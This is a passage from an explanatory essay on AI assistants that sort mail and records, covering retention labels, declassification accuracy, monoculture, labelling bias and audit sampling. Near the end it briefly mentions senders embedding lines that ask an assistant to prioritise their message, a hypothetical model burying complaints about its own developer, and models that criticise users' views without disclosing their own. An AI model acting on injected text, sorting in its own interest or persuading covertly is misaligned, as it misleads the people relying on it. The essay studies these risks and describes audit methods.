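Senders are also in a weaker position. The Instagram accounts had weekly statistics on their reach, and the Republican fundraisers could see donations fall. A tenant who writes once to a housing office has no such figures and may take silence for a refusal. Researchers could test Gmail's filter by opening new accounts, but they can't easily copy an assistant that has learned from several years of one person's correspondence.

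A reader who finds nothing about a strike in her news feed may still hear about it on the radio. But if her assistant sets aside an email, she can search for it only if she knows what to look for, and a sender who believes it arrived may not write again until after a deadline has passed.

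## What happens when labels last, from records management

An email that an assistant sets aside still exists, and someone can find it if the sender calls. In a records system, a label can also set the date on which the email will be deleted.

Records managers look after the documents that an organisation keeps as evidence of its work. When a clerk or software labels a document "building maintenance", the label determines where people will find it and, in many systems, who may open it. The label often comes with a retention label, which sets how long the organisation keeps the document and when it may destroy it. Public offices in New Zealand, for example, follow "disposal authorities", which set how long each class of record is kept and what happens to it afterwards, usually destruction or transfer to the national archive. Whoever chooses a document's class therefore also decides how long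 it is kept, perhaps without noticing. According to Archives New Zealand's *Archives in the cloud* (2024), there are thousands of classes and subclasses across government.

Destroying records is a normal part of records management. Storage costs money, data protection law limits how long an organisation can keep personal details, and old drafts make searches harder.

### From a wrong tag to a lawful deletion

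Suppose the ministry that consulted the public keeps organisations' responses for ten years and campaign letters for two. The assistant tags a charity's letter about volunteer drivers as "campaign".

| Time | What happens | What could still put it right |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | The letter goes into the campaign folder with a two-year retention label | Changing the tag |
| Month 8 | An official searches the organisations' folder for "volunteers" and finds nothing | Changing the tag, or searching both folders |
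| Month 24 | The system deletes the campaign folder, as the ministry's policy requires | Restoring a backup |
| Month 27 | The system overwrites the last backup | Nothing within the ministry |
| Month 36 | The charity challenges the rule in court and asks for its letter | A copy in the charity's own files |

The ministry can no longer undo the error after month 27. Its best chance of catching it came in month 8, but a search that misses a letter gives the same result as a search for a letter that never arrived. Nobody broke a rule, because every step after the first day was correct for a letter with that tag. The deletion also removes the evidence of the mistake, so nobody can count how many letters in the folder had the wrong tag.

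### Fourteen volumes on blood safety

Something similar happened in Britain in the 1990s with paper files and human clerks, though the original label may not have been an innocent mistake. Patients had caught HIV and hepatitis C from blood transfusions and blood products, and some sued. An important question was why Britain began screening donated blood for hepatitis C later than other developed countries. The Advisory Committee on the Virological Safety of Blood had advised on screening, and its minutes and papers from May 1989 to February 1992 filled volumes 4 to 17 of a Department of Health file.

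The Department of Health's *Hepatitis C Litigation* (2000), an internal audit, reconstructed the events from the index slips. In February and March 1993 staff closed the volumes and marked them for review five years after the last paper in each, which was normal. In July someone overrode this, marked all fourteen for destruction after one to four and a half years, and sent them to the records store. Volumes 1 to 3 kept long review periods, and the auditors could not find out why.

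The store destroyed volume 4 on 29 September 1994, almost ten months before its review date. In June 1995 a medical officer gathering papers for the hepatitis C litigation told the department's solicitors that the volume had apparently gone. That was a clear warning about the other thirteen volumes, which the store destroyed between October 1997 and November 1998. The Infected Blood Inquiry's *The Report* (2024) found no sign that anyone recalled them before January 2000. It concluded that recalling them by September 1997 would have revealed the short destruction dates in time to save the last volumes.

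When the official file was lost, the committee's chairman still had what were probably complete copies of its contents. Someone disposed of these soon after he retired in August 1999, and a few months later the department's solicitor asked him for them. Officials later recovered many of the papers elsewhere, including a fuller set of minutes from the department's barrister. People who destroy a copy seldom know whether any others exist, so they can make a loss permanent without realizing it.

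The auditors thought an inexperienced member of staff had probably marked the files without knowing their importance. The inquiry rejected this, since nobody had identified the person. It found that a civil servant had more likely than not chosen to destroy the files because of their contents, although it called any conclusion tentative. On either account, the staff at the store did the same thing, because the instruction they received did not show the motive behind it.

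Software might have prevented the loss. The auditors reported that the department's planned electronic system would check for inconsistent markings within a series, and would return a volume to its owners if it was marked for destruction while neighbouring volumes were marked only for review. But software can also leave investigators with less evidence. In this case the index slips survived, although the destruction certificates recorded only the weight of the paper. In August 2026 the US National Archives advised agencies that their use of AI does not automatically create federal records (Graham, 2026, *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*). An agency may therefore keep a label without keeping the reasoning behind it.

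### The State Department's cables

The US State Department has used a model to label historical records on a large scale, and it has published enough figures for outsiders to check its claims. US officials must review classified records of permanent value after 25 years. The records are then declassified automatically unless a reviewer finds a reason to exempt them. The department's reviewers handle more than 100,000 diplomatic cables (messages between Washington and its posts abroad) a year, and they expect more than 650,000 a year by 2030.

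Jeffery Charlston, who ran the review programme, described the model in *Perspectives on History* (2023). The U.S. Department of State trained it on reviewers' decisions from 2020 and 2021 about cables from 1995 and 1996. The model gives each new cable a score from 0 to 1, and a low score means that the cable resembles those that reviewers had released. In a test on 78,023 cables from 1997, a score below 0.01 meant "declassify", a score above 0.90 meant "exempt", and anything in between was left to people. Reviewers had already decided on all of these cables, so the department could compare their decisions with the model's. The number of cables comes from the department's *Piloting Machine Learning for Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Requests* (2023).

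| Model's label | Cables | Conflicts with reviewers | Conflict rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declassify | 48,707 | 346 | 0.71% |
| Exempt | 883 | 164 | 18.57% |
| Unsure | 28,433 | – | – |

Officials have given different figures for the test. The department's chief data scientist spoke of "around 96% agreement", according to Government Executive's *State Dept. looks to AI for declassification, FOIA processing*. Graviss (2023), the department's chief data officer, told the Senate that the model was over 97% accurate. The slides give 98.97% for the cables on which the model reached a decision. They also show that declassifying every cable unread would have agreed with reviewers on 96.53% of them, because reviewers had exempted only 3.47%, so an agreement rate of 96% is poor evidence that a model can recognise which cables should stay secret.

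Comparing 98.97% with 96.53% overstates the model's advantage, because only the second figure includes the cables it was unsure about. Reviewers had exempted 1,065 (346 + 719) of the 49,590 cables that the model decided, so declassifying all 49,590 unread would have been right 97.85% of the time. The model made 510 errors, about half the 1,065 that this blanket rule would have made.

The error rate is higher among the cables that reviewers wanted to protect. There were about 2,707 of these, or 3.47% of 78,023. The model labelled 346 of them "declassify", a miss rate of about 13%. It correctly labelled 719 as exempt and left the remaining 1,640 or so to people. The 0.71% in the table is the same 346 cables as a share of all the cables the model cleared.

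### How 99% can hide 58%

*Automating Declassification and FOIA Requests* (Stehle, Gersch and colleagues, 2024) reports that in 2023 the department used the model on 121,536 cables from 1998. The model at first labelled 60% of the cables "declassify" and 1% "exempt", and was unsure about 39%. Reviewers agreed with 99.9% of the "declassify" labels they checked and 86.9% of the "exempt" labels, both better than expected. The department then retrained the model with their answers. The retrained model labelled 91% "declassify" and 1% "exempt", and was unsure about 8%.

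A second check went less well. Reviewers agreed with 99.5% of 2,037 "declassify" labels but only 58.1% of 405 "exempt" labels, below the 85% the department had expected.

An overall agreement rate would barely reflect reviewers' disagreement with the "exempt" labels. Of every 1,000 cables, the retrained model labelled 910 "declassify" and 10 "exempt". If the checked cables were typical, reviewers would agree with 99.5% of the "declassify" labels (about 905) and 58.1% of the "exempt" labels (about 6). They would therefore agree with about 911 of the 920 labels, or 99%, while rejecting about four in ten of the "exempt" labels. Even if they rejected every "exempt" label, the overall rate would be 98.4%.

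The rejected labels may have been right. Stehle and colleagues say the figure was low because reviewers had misinterpreted the guidance on declassification, and that the department fixed this by going over the policy with them. That is plausible, since the model had learned from earlier reviewers' decisions and would disagree with reviewers who newly misread the guidance. But Stehle and colleagues give no agreement rate for the corrected decisions, so nobody outside the department can tell how many of the 170 labels were right.

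A cable that wrongly stays secret is a loss to historians, but an official can release it later, whereas the department can't make foreign governments forget a cable it has published. Yet reviewers checked every "exempt" label and only a random sample of the "declassify" labels, because checking all of those too would undo nearly all the labor the model saves. The department's main protection against premature release is the cut-off, which requires much higher confidence from the model to clear a cable than to withhold one. The department also searches separately for highly classified or sensitive information.

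In the end the department accepted the model's label for 80% of the 1998 cables, or about 97,000. If reviewers would have objected to 0.5% of those labels, as they did in the second check, about 490 cables lost protection that a reviewer would have kept. The department estimates that the accepted labels are 99% accurate, give or take one percentage point, so there could be anywhere from almost no errors to about 1,900. Most of these cables are probably harmless after 25 years, and human reviewers would have made mistakes too.

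The department's best defence is a version of the clerical view's argument about volume. The U.S. Department of State's *AI Pilot Results* (2024) reports that by June 2024 the model had reviewed 450,000 cables and cut the number that people had to read by 80%. When someone at a public meeting asked about wrongly released records, the official Eric Stein replied, "Should we just not release anything then and keep the status quo?"

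A model trained on old decisions can also apply an outdated policy. Charlston's team had people review a sample of the 1998 cables first, so that the model could adjust to new topics and to the sensitivities of 2023. Those sensitivities keep changing. *Updated Department of State Declassification Referral Waiver* (Powers, 2026) announced that in June 2026 the department widened the range of its older information that other agencies may release without consulting it.

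### A test on the millennium bug

The State Department's model assigned one of two labels or neither. Disposal labels are harder to assign because there are so many. From February to July 2022, Archives New Zealand had Amazon and Microsoft each build a system to pick the right disposal class for a document. They used about 1,400 records that officials had already classified by hand. The records dated from the late 1990s and covered the agriculture ministry's preparations for possible Y2K date errors in older computers.

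The fifth version of Amazon's system chose the same class as the officials 88% of the time. The system that a partner firm built for Microsoft was right 35–45% of the time after training on 100 documents, and 75–85% after 1,000. That improvement is encouraging for common types of record, but less so for types with only a handful of examples, which may include some of the records an archive most wants to keep.

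The harm from a 12% error rate depends on which classes the system confuses. If it mistakes a training invoice for a travel invoice, and the office keeps both for seven years, the mistake may never matter. If it files a minister's decision with the invoices, the office will destroy a record that belongs in the national archive. The published results don't separate these cases. They also don't include the score a system would get by giving every document the most common class, which could be high for records on a single subject.

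Archives New Zealand concluded that the technology was promising but did not specify how accurate the labelling would have to be before a label could trigger a record's destruction. It also found that software can't apply some of the existing rules, because they were written for people making decisions about paper records. For instance, a rule to destroy a record seven years after a matter is closed depends on someone knowing when that happened.

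### How well people do the same work

Lawyers have compared human and machine-assisted sorting more directly. In an American lawsuit, each side can ask for the other's relevant documents, and traditionally people find them by reading everything. In technology-assisted review, people judge a small part of the collection and software extends those judgements to the rest. Grossman and Cormack (2011) argued in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* that this can give better results and save time.

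Grossman and Cormack took their evidence from a 2009 exercise run by the US standards institute, in which teams searched 836,165 documents from the energy company Enron. They looked at two teams, one from a company called H5 and one from the University of Waterloo, which handled five requests between them. For each request, the teams read between 0.5% and 4.1% of the collection. Their recall averaged 76.7% and their precision 84.7%. The official reviewers, who were mostly volunteer law students for some requests and lawyers from document-review companies for others, judged a sample of documents one by one. Grossman and Cormack estimated that these reviewers would have done worse than the two teams on the whole collection.

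This is good evidence against treating human review as the gold standard, but the comparison was not quite even. Cormack had worked on Waterloo's entry. The teams could consult the senior lawyer who had the final say on relevance, while the reviewers worked from that lawyer's written guidelines. The teams could also appeal the reviewers' verdicts. Verdicts that nobody appealed counted as correct, which hid some of the reviewers' mistakes, but the teams had good reason to appeal the ones that hurt them. The comparison shows that two skilled teams beat these particular reviewers. Experienced lawyers with time to check each other's work might have done better. A person also looked at every document that Waterloo's team handed over, so its method was not automatic.

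Even the better method missed 23 of every 100 relevant documents. In a lawsuit this is usually tolerable, because both sides must preserve their originals and a later request can bring up what the search missed. An archive that destroyed everything such a search left out would permanently lose nearly a quarter of what it meant to keep. A less accurate human reviewer would lose even more. The legal research is therefore a good reason to let software help with the sorting, but not to delete the rest straight away.

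Today's language models are far better at interpreting documents than the systems in any of these tests, so an office that starts now should expect fewer errors.

### Clearing the digital heap

British departments have accumulated more than two decades of emails, shared drives and abandoned folders, which the government's guidance *AI Insights*, updated in November 2025, calls "the digital heap". By law, departments must consider their records for permanent preservation before the records are 20 years old, but they can't find the valuable ones by hand. In 2022 a team at the Cabinet Office used software to review over 5 million items, and deleted more than 1.5 million of them as redundant, trivial or outdated. The software, which took several years to build, looked for telling words and phrases and weighed clues such as a document's format and location.

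The guidance treats some error as inevitable, as with human reviewers, and sets stricter limits for irreversible errors. For example, a department might require that less than 1% of the items marked as worthless have historic value, but accept 5% for worthless items that the software misses, since keeping them does little harm. Even if only 1% of 1.5 million deleted items had been worth keeping, 15,000 documents would have been lost. The guidance doesn't report the error rate of the Cabinet Office's tool, so this figure illustrates the benchmark rather than estimating the actual loss.

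Some labels cover many documents. When a team at Britain's energy department asks for a new shared site, it fills in a form about the site's purpose and value. An automated process then gives the site a retention label, which applies to everything anyone creates there. This keeps labels consistent and saves staff from labeling each file. But if the team understates the value of its work on the form, every document on the site gets too short a retention period, and one that a public inquiry asks for ten years later may already have been deleted.

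The guidance also suggests that software could rank sites and email accounts by importance and assign, say, the bottom 40–50% to a short retention period. With a fixed percentage, an account's retention period would depend partly on which other accounts it is ranked against. Another idea, which the guidance describes as in its infancy, is to keep a daily AI summary of someone's chat messages and delete the messages. Readers could then no longer check the summary against the messages.

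Most of the British successes so far involve old collections that nobody is adding to. As of November 2025, the guidance identified no mature use in UK government of trainable software that labels documents in live Microsoft 365 systems. It did suggest a use for the sorting that email programs already do. Microsoft's Focused Inbox moves messages it classifies as trivial or unsolicited to a second tab, and a department could explore giving those messages a shorter retention period than the rest of the account. A label meant to save someone time would then also help determine how long the message is kept.

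The department's records staff would have to decide whether the sorting was reliable enough for this. The guidance suggests that users could help, because they can turn the feature off if it mislabels their mail, so leaving it on might indicate that it is mostly right. This is weak evidence, because people who never open the second tab will leave the feature on whether it is right or wrong. Once the shorter period has run out, they will no longer be able to check.

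## Whether an AI's sorting leans in a consistent direction

Sorting errors do more harm when they keep falling on one kind of record. Suppose 1,000 people answer a ministry's consultation, 600 in favour of a draft rule and 400 against it, and an assistant sorts the answers with 90% accuracy. If it missorts 10% of each group, it puts 60 supporters in the "against" pile and 40 opponents in the "for" pile. The ministry then counts 420 opponents (400 + 60 − 40), because most of the errors cancel out. If all 100 errors are opponents sorted as supporters, the ministry counts only 300.

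Even random errors blur the differences between groups. If 80% of charities and 60% of companies object to a rule, and the assistant gets a random fifth of the answers wrong, the ministry will see objection rates of 68% and 56%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 12, but charities still appear more opposed than companies. Errors that tend to go in the same direction could close the gap completely or reverse it.

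An assistant can be highly accurate and still lean in one direction. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, warn that labels with 95% accuracy can badly distort a result if the errors are related to what the researcher is studying. An assistant that sorts 1,000 answers with 95% accuracy makes 50 errors. If all 50 fall on the 100 answers that come from small charities, it has mislabelled half of that group.

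### One sorter for many offices

Errors can also combine across offices, so that every office sets aside letters from the same senders. Suppose 1,000 charities each write to three ministries, and each ministry's assistant wrongly sets aside a tenth of the letters. If the three assistants make unrelated mistakes, an average of 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 charity has its letters set aside by all three ministries. If the ministries all use the same model, and it makes the same mistakes each time, this happens to 100 charities. Each ministry sets aside 100 letters in both cases, so none of them could detect the difference from its own mail.

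Researchers call this reliance on a single system algorithmic monoculture, after fields planted with a single crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that monoculture can make decisions worse overall even when the shared algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or an algorithm that gives every firm the same ranking. The firms then choose in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate still available.

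If both firms use the algorithm, the firm that chooses second gets the runner-up from a list whose errors have already affected the first choice. Its own human evaluator would have given it an independent ranking. That independence is valuable if, when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's top choice is better on average than its second choice. The firm that chooses second also does better if its rival used a less accurate ranking, because the rival is then more likely to have missed the best candidate. Under these two conditions, there is always some algorithm more accurate than the human evaluators that both firms will adopt, even though both would be better off if neither did.

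The theorem shows that this harm can happen, but not how often. The harm disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough, because a perfect ranking would send the two best candidates to the two firms. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. It leaves open how large the loss could be in other models.

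Letters also differ from job candidates, because one ministry can read a letter without taking it away from another. Kleinberg and Raghavan's result therefore applies best where offices compete, such as when recruiters open CVs in the order an assistant suggests. But the 100 charities would go unheard even without competition. Kleinberg and Raghavan treat this kind of exclusion as a separate concern, which better average accuracy would not necessarily remove.

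Buying assistants from different companies may reduce shared errors less than one would expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. The errors of more accurate models matched more often, even when the models came from different companies.

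Kim and colleagues also simulated firms that advertise the same job and interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interviews. When each firm ranked applicants with a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants were presumably a poor match for the job, so the 20% includes sensible rejections as well as shared mistakes.

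### Texts that divide models and people alike

The best evidence against a general lean is that models and people have trouble with the same texts. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated classification tasks from 14 published political science studies. For each study, 13 models and the three researchers, all doctoral students, labelled the same 100 texts using the same written rules. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

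In the seven tasks on which the students agreed most, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model except the oldest scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against them. In the other seven, the students' alpha was 0.28, and those models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. The models also disagreed with students more often on texts that the students disagreed about. In the more reliable tasks, the models matched one student about 89% of the time when the other two agreed about a text, and 66% of the time when the other two disagreed.

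Because the students had reconstructed the rules from the published articles with some help from a language model, the tasks might have been unusually easy for models. Three more studies therefore used detailed rules that other researchers had written. In one, which sorted political texts into three categories, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the original coders about as well as those coders agreed with each other (0.44 and 0.45). In a study of nostalgia in party politics, GPT-5.5 scored 0.54 and a Google model 0.57, compared with 0.56 among the original coders. The third had 12 categories of political violence in Pakistan. GPT-5.5 scored 0.64 against the original labels and Claude Opus 4.6 0.67, both well above the students' 0.46.

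Nakamura and colleagues also recruited five subject experts, who labelled texts from two of the 14 studies. The researchers chose the ten texts from each study on which the models agreed most and the ten on which they agreed least.

| Pair of labellers | Agreement on texts where models agreed most | Agreement on texts where models agreed least |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 93.3% | 60.0% |
| Two models | 98.6% | 57.1% |
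| An expert and a model | 89.5% | 56.4% |
| An expert and a student | 90.0% | 55.5% |

The texts that divided the models also divided experts with doctorates who worked on the subject. On the easier texts, the experts disagreed with the models about as often as with the students, so there is no sign of a large mistake shared by all the models. Vague rules explain some of the disagreement. When the students rewrote the rules for one task, agreement among them (alpha) rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models improved too.

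These figures don't show the direction of the disagreements. If an official and an assistant differ on ten letters in every hundred, they agree 90% of the time, whether the differences are evenly split or the assistant has labeled ten letters from small charities "campaign". Even if all ten letters are borderline, an assistant that settles every borderline case against small charities has a lean. People may also share a model's lean, and their agreement with the model would then hide it.

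The human standard was also fairly low. The students had no practice round and didn't discuss hard cases. Nakamura and colleagues say a trained team would probably agree more. All the labellers had detailed rules, whereas an inbox assistant may have little more than the names of the tabs.

Other comparisons found similar results, with exceptions. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, a person and a model agreed slightly more (0.55) than two people did (0.49) about the values in survey answers. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) tested whether a model's labels were statistically equivalent to human ones. The model passed the test on film ratings but failed it on political claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact.

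### Associations from training

Researchers can test for a lean directly by changing one detail of an item and keeping everything else the same. *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to 500 invented emergency department cases. Each case had one version with no social description and 23 that described the patient as, for example, Black, homeless or high-income. Nine models answered four questions about each version, including whether the case was urgent. Apart from random variation, any difference in a model's answers between versions of a case must come from the description.

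The effect on urgency was small. Only two of the nine models showed significant differences between groups, and these were about 3% of the urgency score. Across all the models, Black, homeless, Native American and transgender patients were slightly more likely to get the label "urgent". They would therefore get care sooner, although in a crowded department other patients would wait longer.

The same models leaned much more when judging whether a patient needed a mental health assessment. All nine showed significant differences, and GPT-4o's score for recommending one was 73% higher when the patient was homeless. High-income patients were also more likely to get a recommendation for advanced tests such as CT scans. Perhaps the models could judge urgency largely from the vital signs in each case, while the need for a mental health assessment left more room for stereotypes. If so, a lean will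 be strongest where the item gives the least information about the right label.

The published version of the study was larger, with 1,000 cases, 32 patient backgrounds and more than 1.7 million answers. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) reports much the same pattern. The models date from 2024. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes the first independent evaluation of a newer product, ChatGPT Health, which tells the public how urgently they need care. Unlike the earlier study, this evaluation found no significant effect of race or gender, according to epocrates' *ChatGPT under triages high risk emergencies in structured evaluation*.

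They did find that the tool recommended too little urgency in 52% of emergencies. When the symptoms in a case were played down, the odds of a shift towards less urgent care were 11.7 times as high, which would raise a 10% chance to about 57%. ChatGPT Health advises one patient at a time and doesn't sort a queue, but an assistant that marks letters "urgent" makes a similar judgement. If it leans the same way, families who write politely about the smell in their water will wait longer than people who complain loudly.

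Even training that improves a model can create a lean. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) gave ten models a job vacancy and two applicants, and asked which one to call for an interview. They varied one applicant's name and graduation date to suggest race, gender and age. They also compared each base model, which has only learned to predict text, with its post-trained version, which has been trained further to act as an assistant.

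Post-training made the models better at choosing applicants by their skills and experience. It also made them 3.6% less likely to call back older applicants, a change that appeared in eight of the ten models. The models' choices became more alike, and the share of applicants they consistently rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. That share ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups, mostly because of age. Bone and colleagues could examine each stage of training separately for one family of models, and the stage that most improved the choice of applicants was also the one that increased the age bias.

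These were fairly small open models, so the figures may not hold for the largest commercial ones. Still, choosing which applicant to call is very close to sorting by priority, and the companies that trained the models presumably did not intend to disadvantage older workers. Learned associations are the possible source of bias with the strongest evidence in tasks like sorting.

Training also gives a model its own idea of what a category means. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) write in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* that "You are awful at this" may count as toxic in an online game but not as hate speech, because it doesn't target a protected group. Someone who asks a model to label "toxic" comments may have either meaning in mind. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026), the same three researchers tested whether nine models applied the user's definition or their own.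 They used five collections of online comments, each with its own definition of toxic, hateful or offensive.

Casanova and colleagues first had models label comments given only the category's name. Adding definitions, examples or both corrected only 34.8% of the original mistakes, and 20.8% of those a model had made with more than 90% confidence. The researchers also had each model explain the category in its own words. Models whose explanations were closer to the official definition tended to label more accurately, which fits the idea that the models were partly applying their own concept of the category. The models were mostly from 2024, and some of their "mistakes" may have been debatable labels in the data.

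### The wording and order of the scheme

The definitions still strongly affected how many comments the models flagged. Casanova and colleagues tested the models with definitions that belonged to other collections. Narrow definitions, such as those of hate speech, made the models flag too few comments, by about 7 to 12 percentage points, while broad ones made them flag too many, by about 9 to 13 points. The person who writes a definition can therefore make the sorting lean in one direction without noticing. The models' reported confidence does not reveal this, since it averaged between 85% and 91% whether the definition was right or wrong.

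A wrong definition didn't always make the models less accurate. They were right 82.6% of the time with one of the borrowed hate speech definitions and 82.0% with the correct definitions. A set of categories can also be skewed by what it leaves out. For example, GPT-4's list of topics in Indian AI policy had no category for civil society advocacy.

Labels can affect a language model's choice even when they carry no information. Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, repeatedly asked 59 versions of language models to choose or rank options when any answer was acceptable. They found uneven choices in 743 of 1,053 tests, including 55% of those using meaningless codes such as "ZK" and "RV" and 78% of those using familiar words such as "risky". One model from the company Cohere chose "RV" in 47 of 48 usable answers, wherever it appeared in the list. Grok 3 chose the first option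 all 50 times, whatever its label.

The models didn't all lean the same way. Of 711 tests of position, 266 showed attraction to the first option and 211 showed avoidance of it. An uneven choice is not an error when every option is acceptable, but an assistant faces a similar choice whenever a letter fits two categories equally well. If it always picks the category listed first, the ministry could increase the "campaign" pile just by putting that category at the top.

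Satla and Nagaraj also tested questions with right answers, though they did not test filing. They counted how often a model changed its answer when the options had new labels or a new order, and subtracted the changes that occurred when they repeated the question unaltered. For 18 model versions, new labels changed about 7 more answers per hundred than repetition did, and a new order about 8 more. For another ten, the figures were 12 and 17. A further 13, tested with slightly different settings, were almost unaffected, with both figures below 1.

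The changes need not lean in one direction. GPT-4o scored 39 out of 50 both before and after Satla and Nagaraj relabelled the options, but five answers had changed from right to wrong and five from wrong to right.

Any of these choices can affect what someone concludes from the sorted material. In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Baumann, Röttger and colleagues had 18 models label texts for 37 social science tasks, with different wordings of the instructions. They used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos are more right-wing on the economy than Labour ones. Judged against the conclusions drawn from human labels, the best models' labels led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time and the smaller models' labels about half the time. The risk ranged from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for some models on political ideology and framing.

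The models more often led researchers to miss a real difference than to find a false one. Scattered errors would have this effect because they blur differences between groups, so the 31% does not measure a consistent lean. Newer models should do better, because Baumann and colleagues found a lower risk with more capable ones. Their results show that a scheme's wording and the choice of model can change what researchers conclude from sorted texts. The evidence on order comes from choices and reasoning questions, so the effect of order on filing is still an inference.

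### Who might intend a lean

The person who sets up the sorting can make it lean on purpose. Baumann and colleagues tested how easily a dishonest researcher could do this with sorted texts, by trying several models and a few wordings of the instructions and keeping the labels that gave the desired result. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real effect, at least one combination produced a false effect. Where there was a real effect, some combination hid it in 98.1% of cases and some combination reversed it in 68.3%. Each set of instructions looked reasonable, so a reader who saw only the final one would have little reason to suspect manipulation. Baumann and colleagues did not accuse any researcher of doing this.

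An official who wants to hear fewer objections could try five definitions of "campaign letter" and keep the one that sets aside the most letters from charities. An official without that motive might get the same result by stopping at the first definition that leaves a manageable number of letters to read.

A developer could also train a model to favour some senders or opinions. Because many offices may use the same model, even a small lean could affect many people. Bone and colleagues show that training can change whom many models favour, which makes deliberate tampering plausible, but the age bias they found looks like a side effect. These studies include no case of a developer deliberately building a lean into sorting.

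Outsiders can try to influence the sorting through what they send. A sender can mark a routine message as a deadline, or add a line asking the assistant to put the message first. In November 2026, Mount Sinai announced a study which found that drug advertisements can influence AI treatment recommendations. The study concerned advice, but an assistant that sorts mail also reads text from people who want something. If many offices use the same model, a trick that works in one office will probably work in the others. None of these sorting studies tested whether such tricks work on current email assistants.

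The remaining possibility is that a model sorts in favour of its own opinions. The closest evidence is about advice. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) asked six models 220 questions with no correct answer, on subjects from cancelling student debt to software design. They first made each model pick a side. They then asked the same questions in the role of a user who leaned one way and wanted help thinking it through.

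When the user leaned against the side the model had picked, 46% of the model's replies criticized the user's position one-sidedly, compared with 16% when the user leaned the same way as the model. In 85% of the critical replies, the model did not disclose that it held a view. Claude Sonnet 5 disclosed a view in 42% of its critical replies, while Meta's Muse Glimmer never did.

Pradhan and colleagues tested advice and did not ask the models to file or rank anything, so their results may not apply to sorting. When asked to argue either side, all six models did so at nearly full strength, with almost no trace of their own choice. Clear instructions might keep a model's opinions out of its sorting in the same way. Researchers could test this by having models rank equally good articles from both sides.

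If a model kept filing complaints about its own developer under "low priority", that would be strong evidence of a lean, but it would not establish intent. The model might be pursuing a goal, the developer might have trained it to sort this way, or the model might have learned this from old office records in which clerks treated such complaints as routine.

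## How sorting decisions can be audited

Suppose the ministry's assistant has set aside 10,000 letters, and the official wants to know how many of them she should have read. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* that checking the items a filter let through, however thoroughly, puts no useful limit on what it missed. Checks on the letters that reached her would give the same results even if all 10,000 were important, so someone has to examine the letters that were set aside.

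### Sampling what the assistant set aside

The official can draw letters from the pile at random and count those that shouldn't be there. The share of misfiled letters in the pile is called the elusion rate, a term from legal document review. Suppose she checks 300 letters and finds no errors. If 1% of the pile were misfiled, the chance of this happening would be about 0.99³⁰⁰, or 5%. She can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%, though a pile of 10,000 could still contain about 100 misfiled letters. (A shortcut called the rule of three gives the same limit by dividing 3 by the number of clean checks.) One misfiled letter in the sample would raise the limit to about 160 letters, and two would raise it to about 210.

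Bringing the limit down to 10 takes far more work. The rule of three gives 3,000 checks, but the exact number is lower because the pile is finite. To be 95% sure that fewer than *m* of *N* letters are misfiled, she must check *N* × (1 − 0.05^(1/*m*)) of them and find no errors, which comes to about 2,600 when *m* is 10. At two minutes a letter, 300 checks take ten hours and 2,600 take 87. Cleverer sampling would save only part of this time. A proof by Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari implies that any method that is right 95% of the time, and that clears an error-free pile as often, must check at least 900 letters on average. To be 95% sure that no letter is misfiled, she would have to check 9,500.

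A low elusion rate can still mean large losses, because it is a share of all the rejected items, most of which are usually unimportant. Baek, Lee and Shin (2026), in *How You Ask Shapes What You Get*, looked for requests for advice among 1.77 million messages to chatbots. Their first filter, which used keywords and a text-similarity model, rejected about 1.23 million messages, and a language model then picked 16,447 requests from the rest. Only 0.4% to 1.6% of the rejected messages they sampled were requests for advice. Applied to all 1.23 million, that rate gives between 4,900 and 19,700 requests, so the first filter may have lost more than the whole process found. This is acceptable in a study of how people phrase requests if the lost ones resemble the others, but it would not be acceptable for a housing office to lose the same share of tenants' repair requests.

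The official therefore also needs to estimate recall, the share of important letters that reached her. If the assistant passed on 2,000 important letters and set aside another 100, recall is about 95%. If it passed on only 100 and set aside another 100, recall is 50%.

When several filters work in sequence, an auditor must also sample from everything that entered the first one. Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, give the example of a keyword search that finds 70% of the relevant documents, software that keeps 80% of those, and human reviewers who keep 75% of what remains. Overall recall is 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75, or 42%, although each stage alone keeps at least 70%. Similarly, an audit of Gmail's AI Inbox that sampled only from the Primary tab would miss whatever Gmail had already sent to Promotions.

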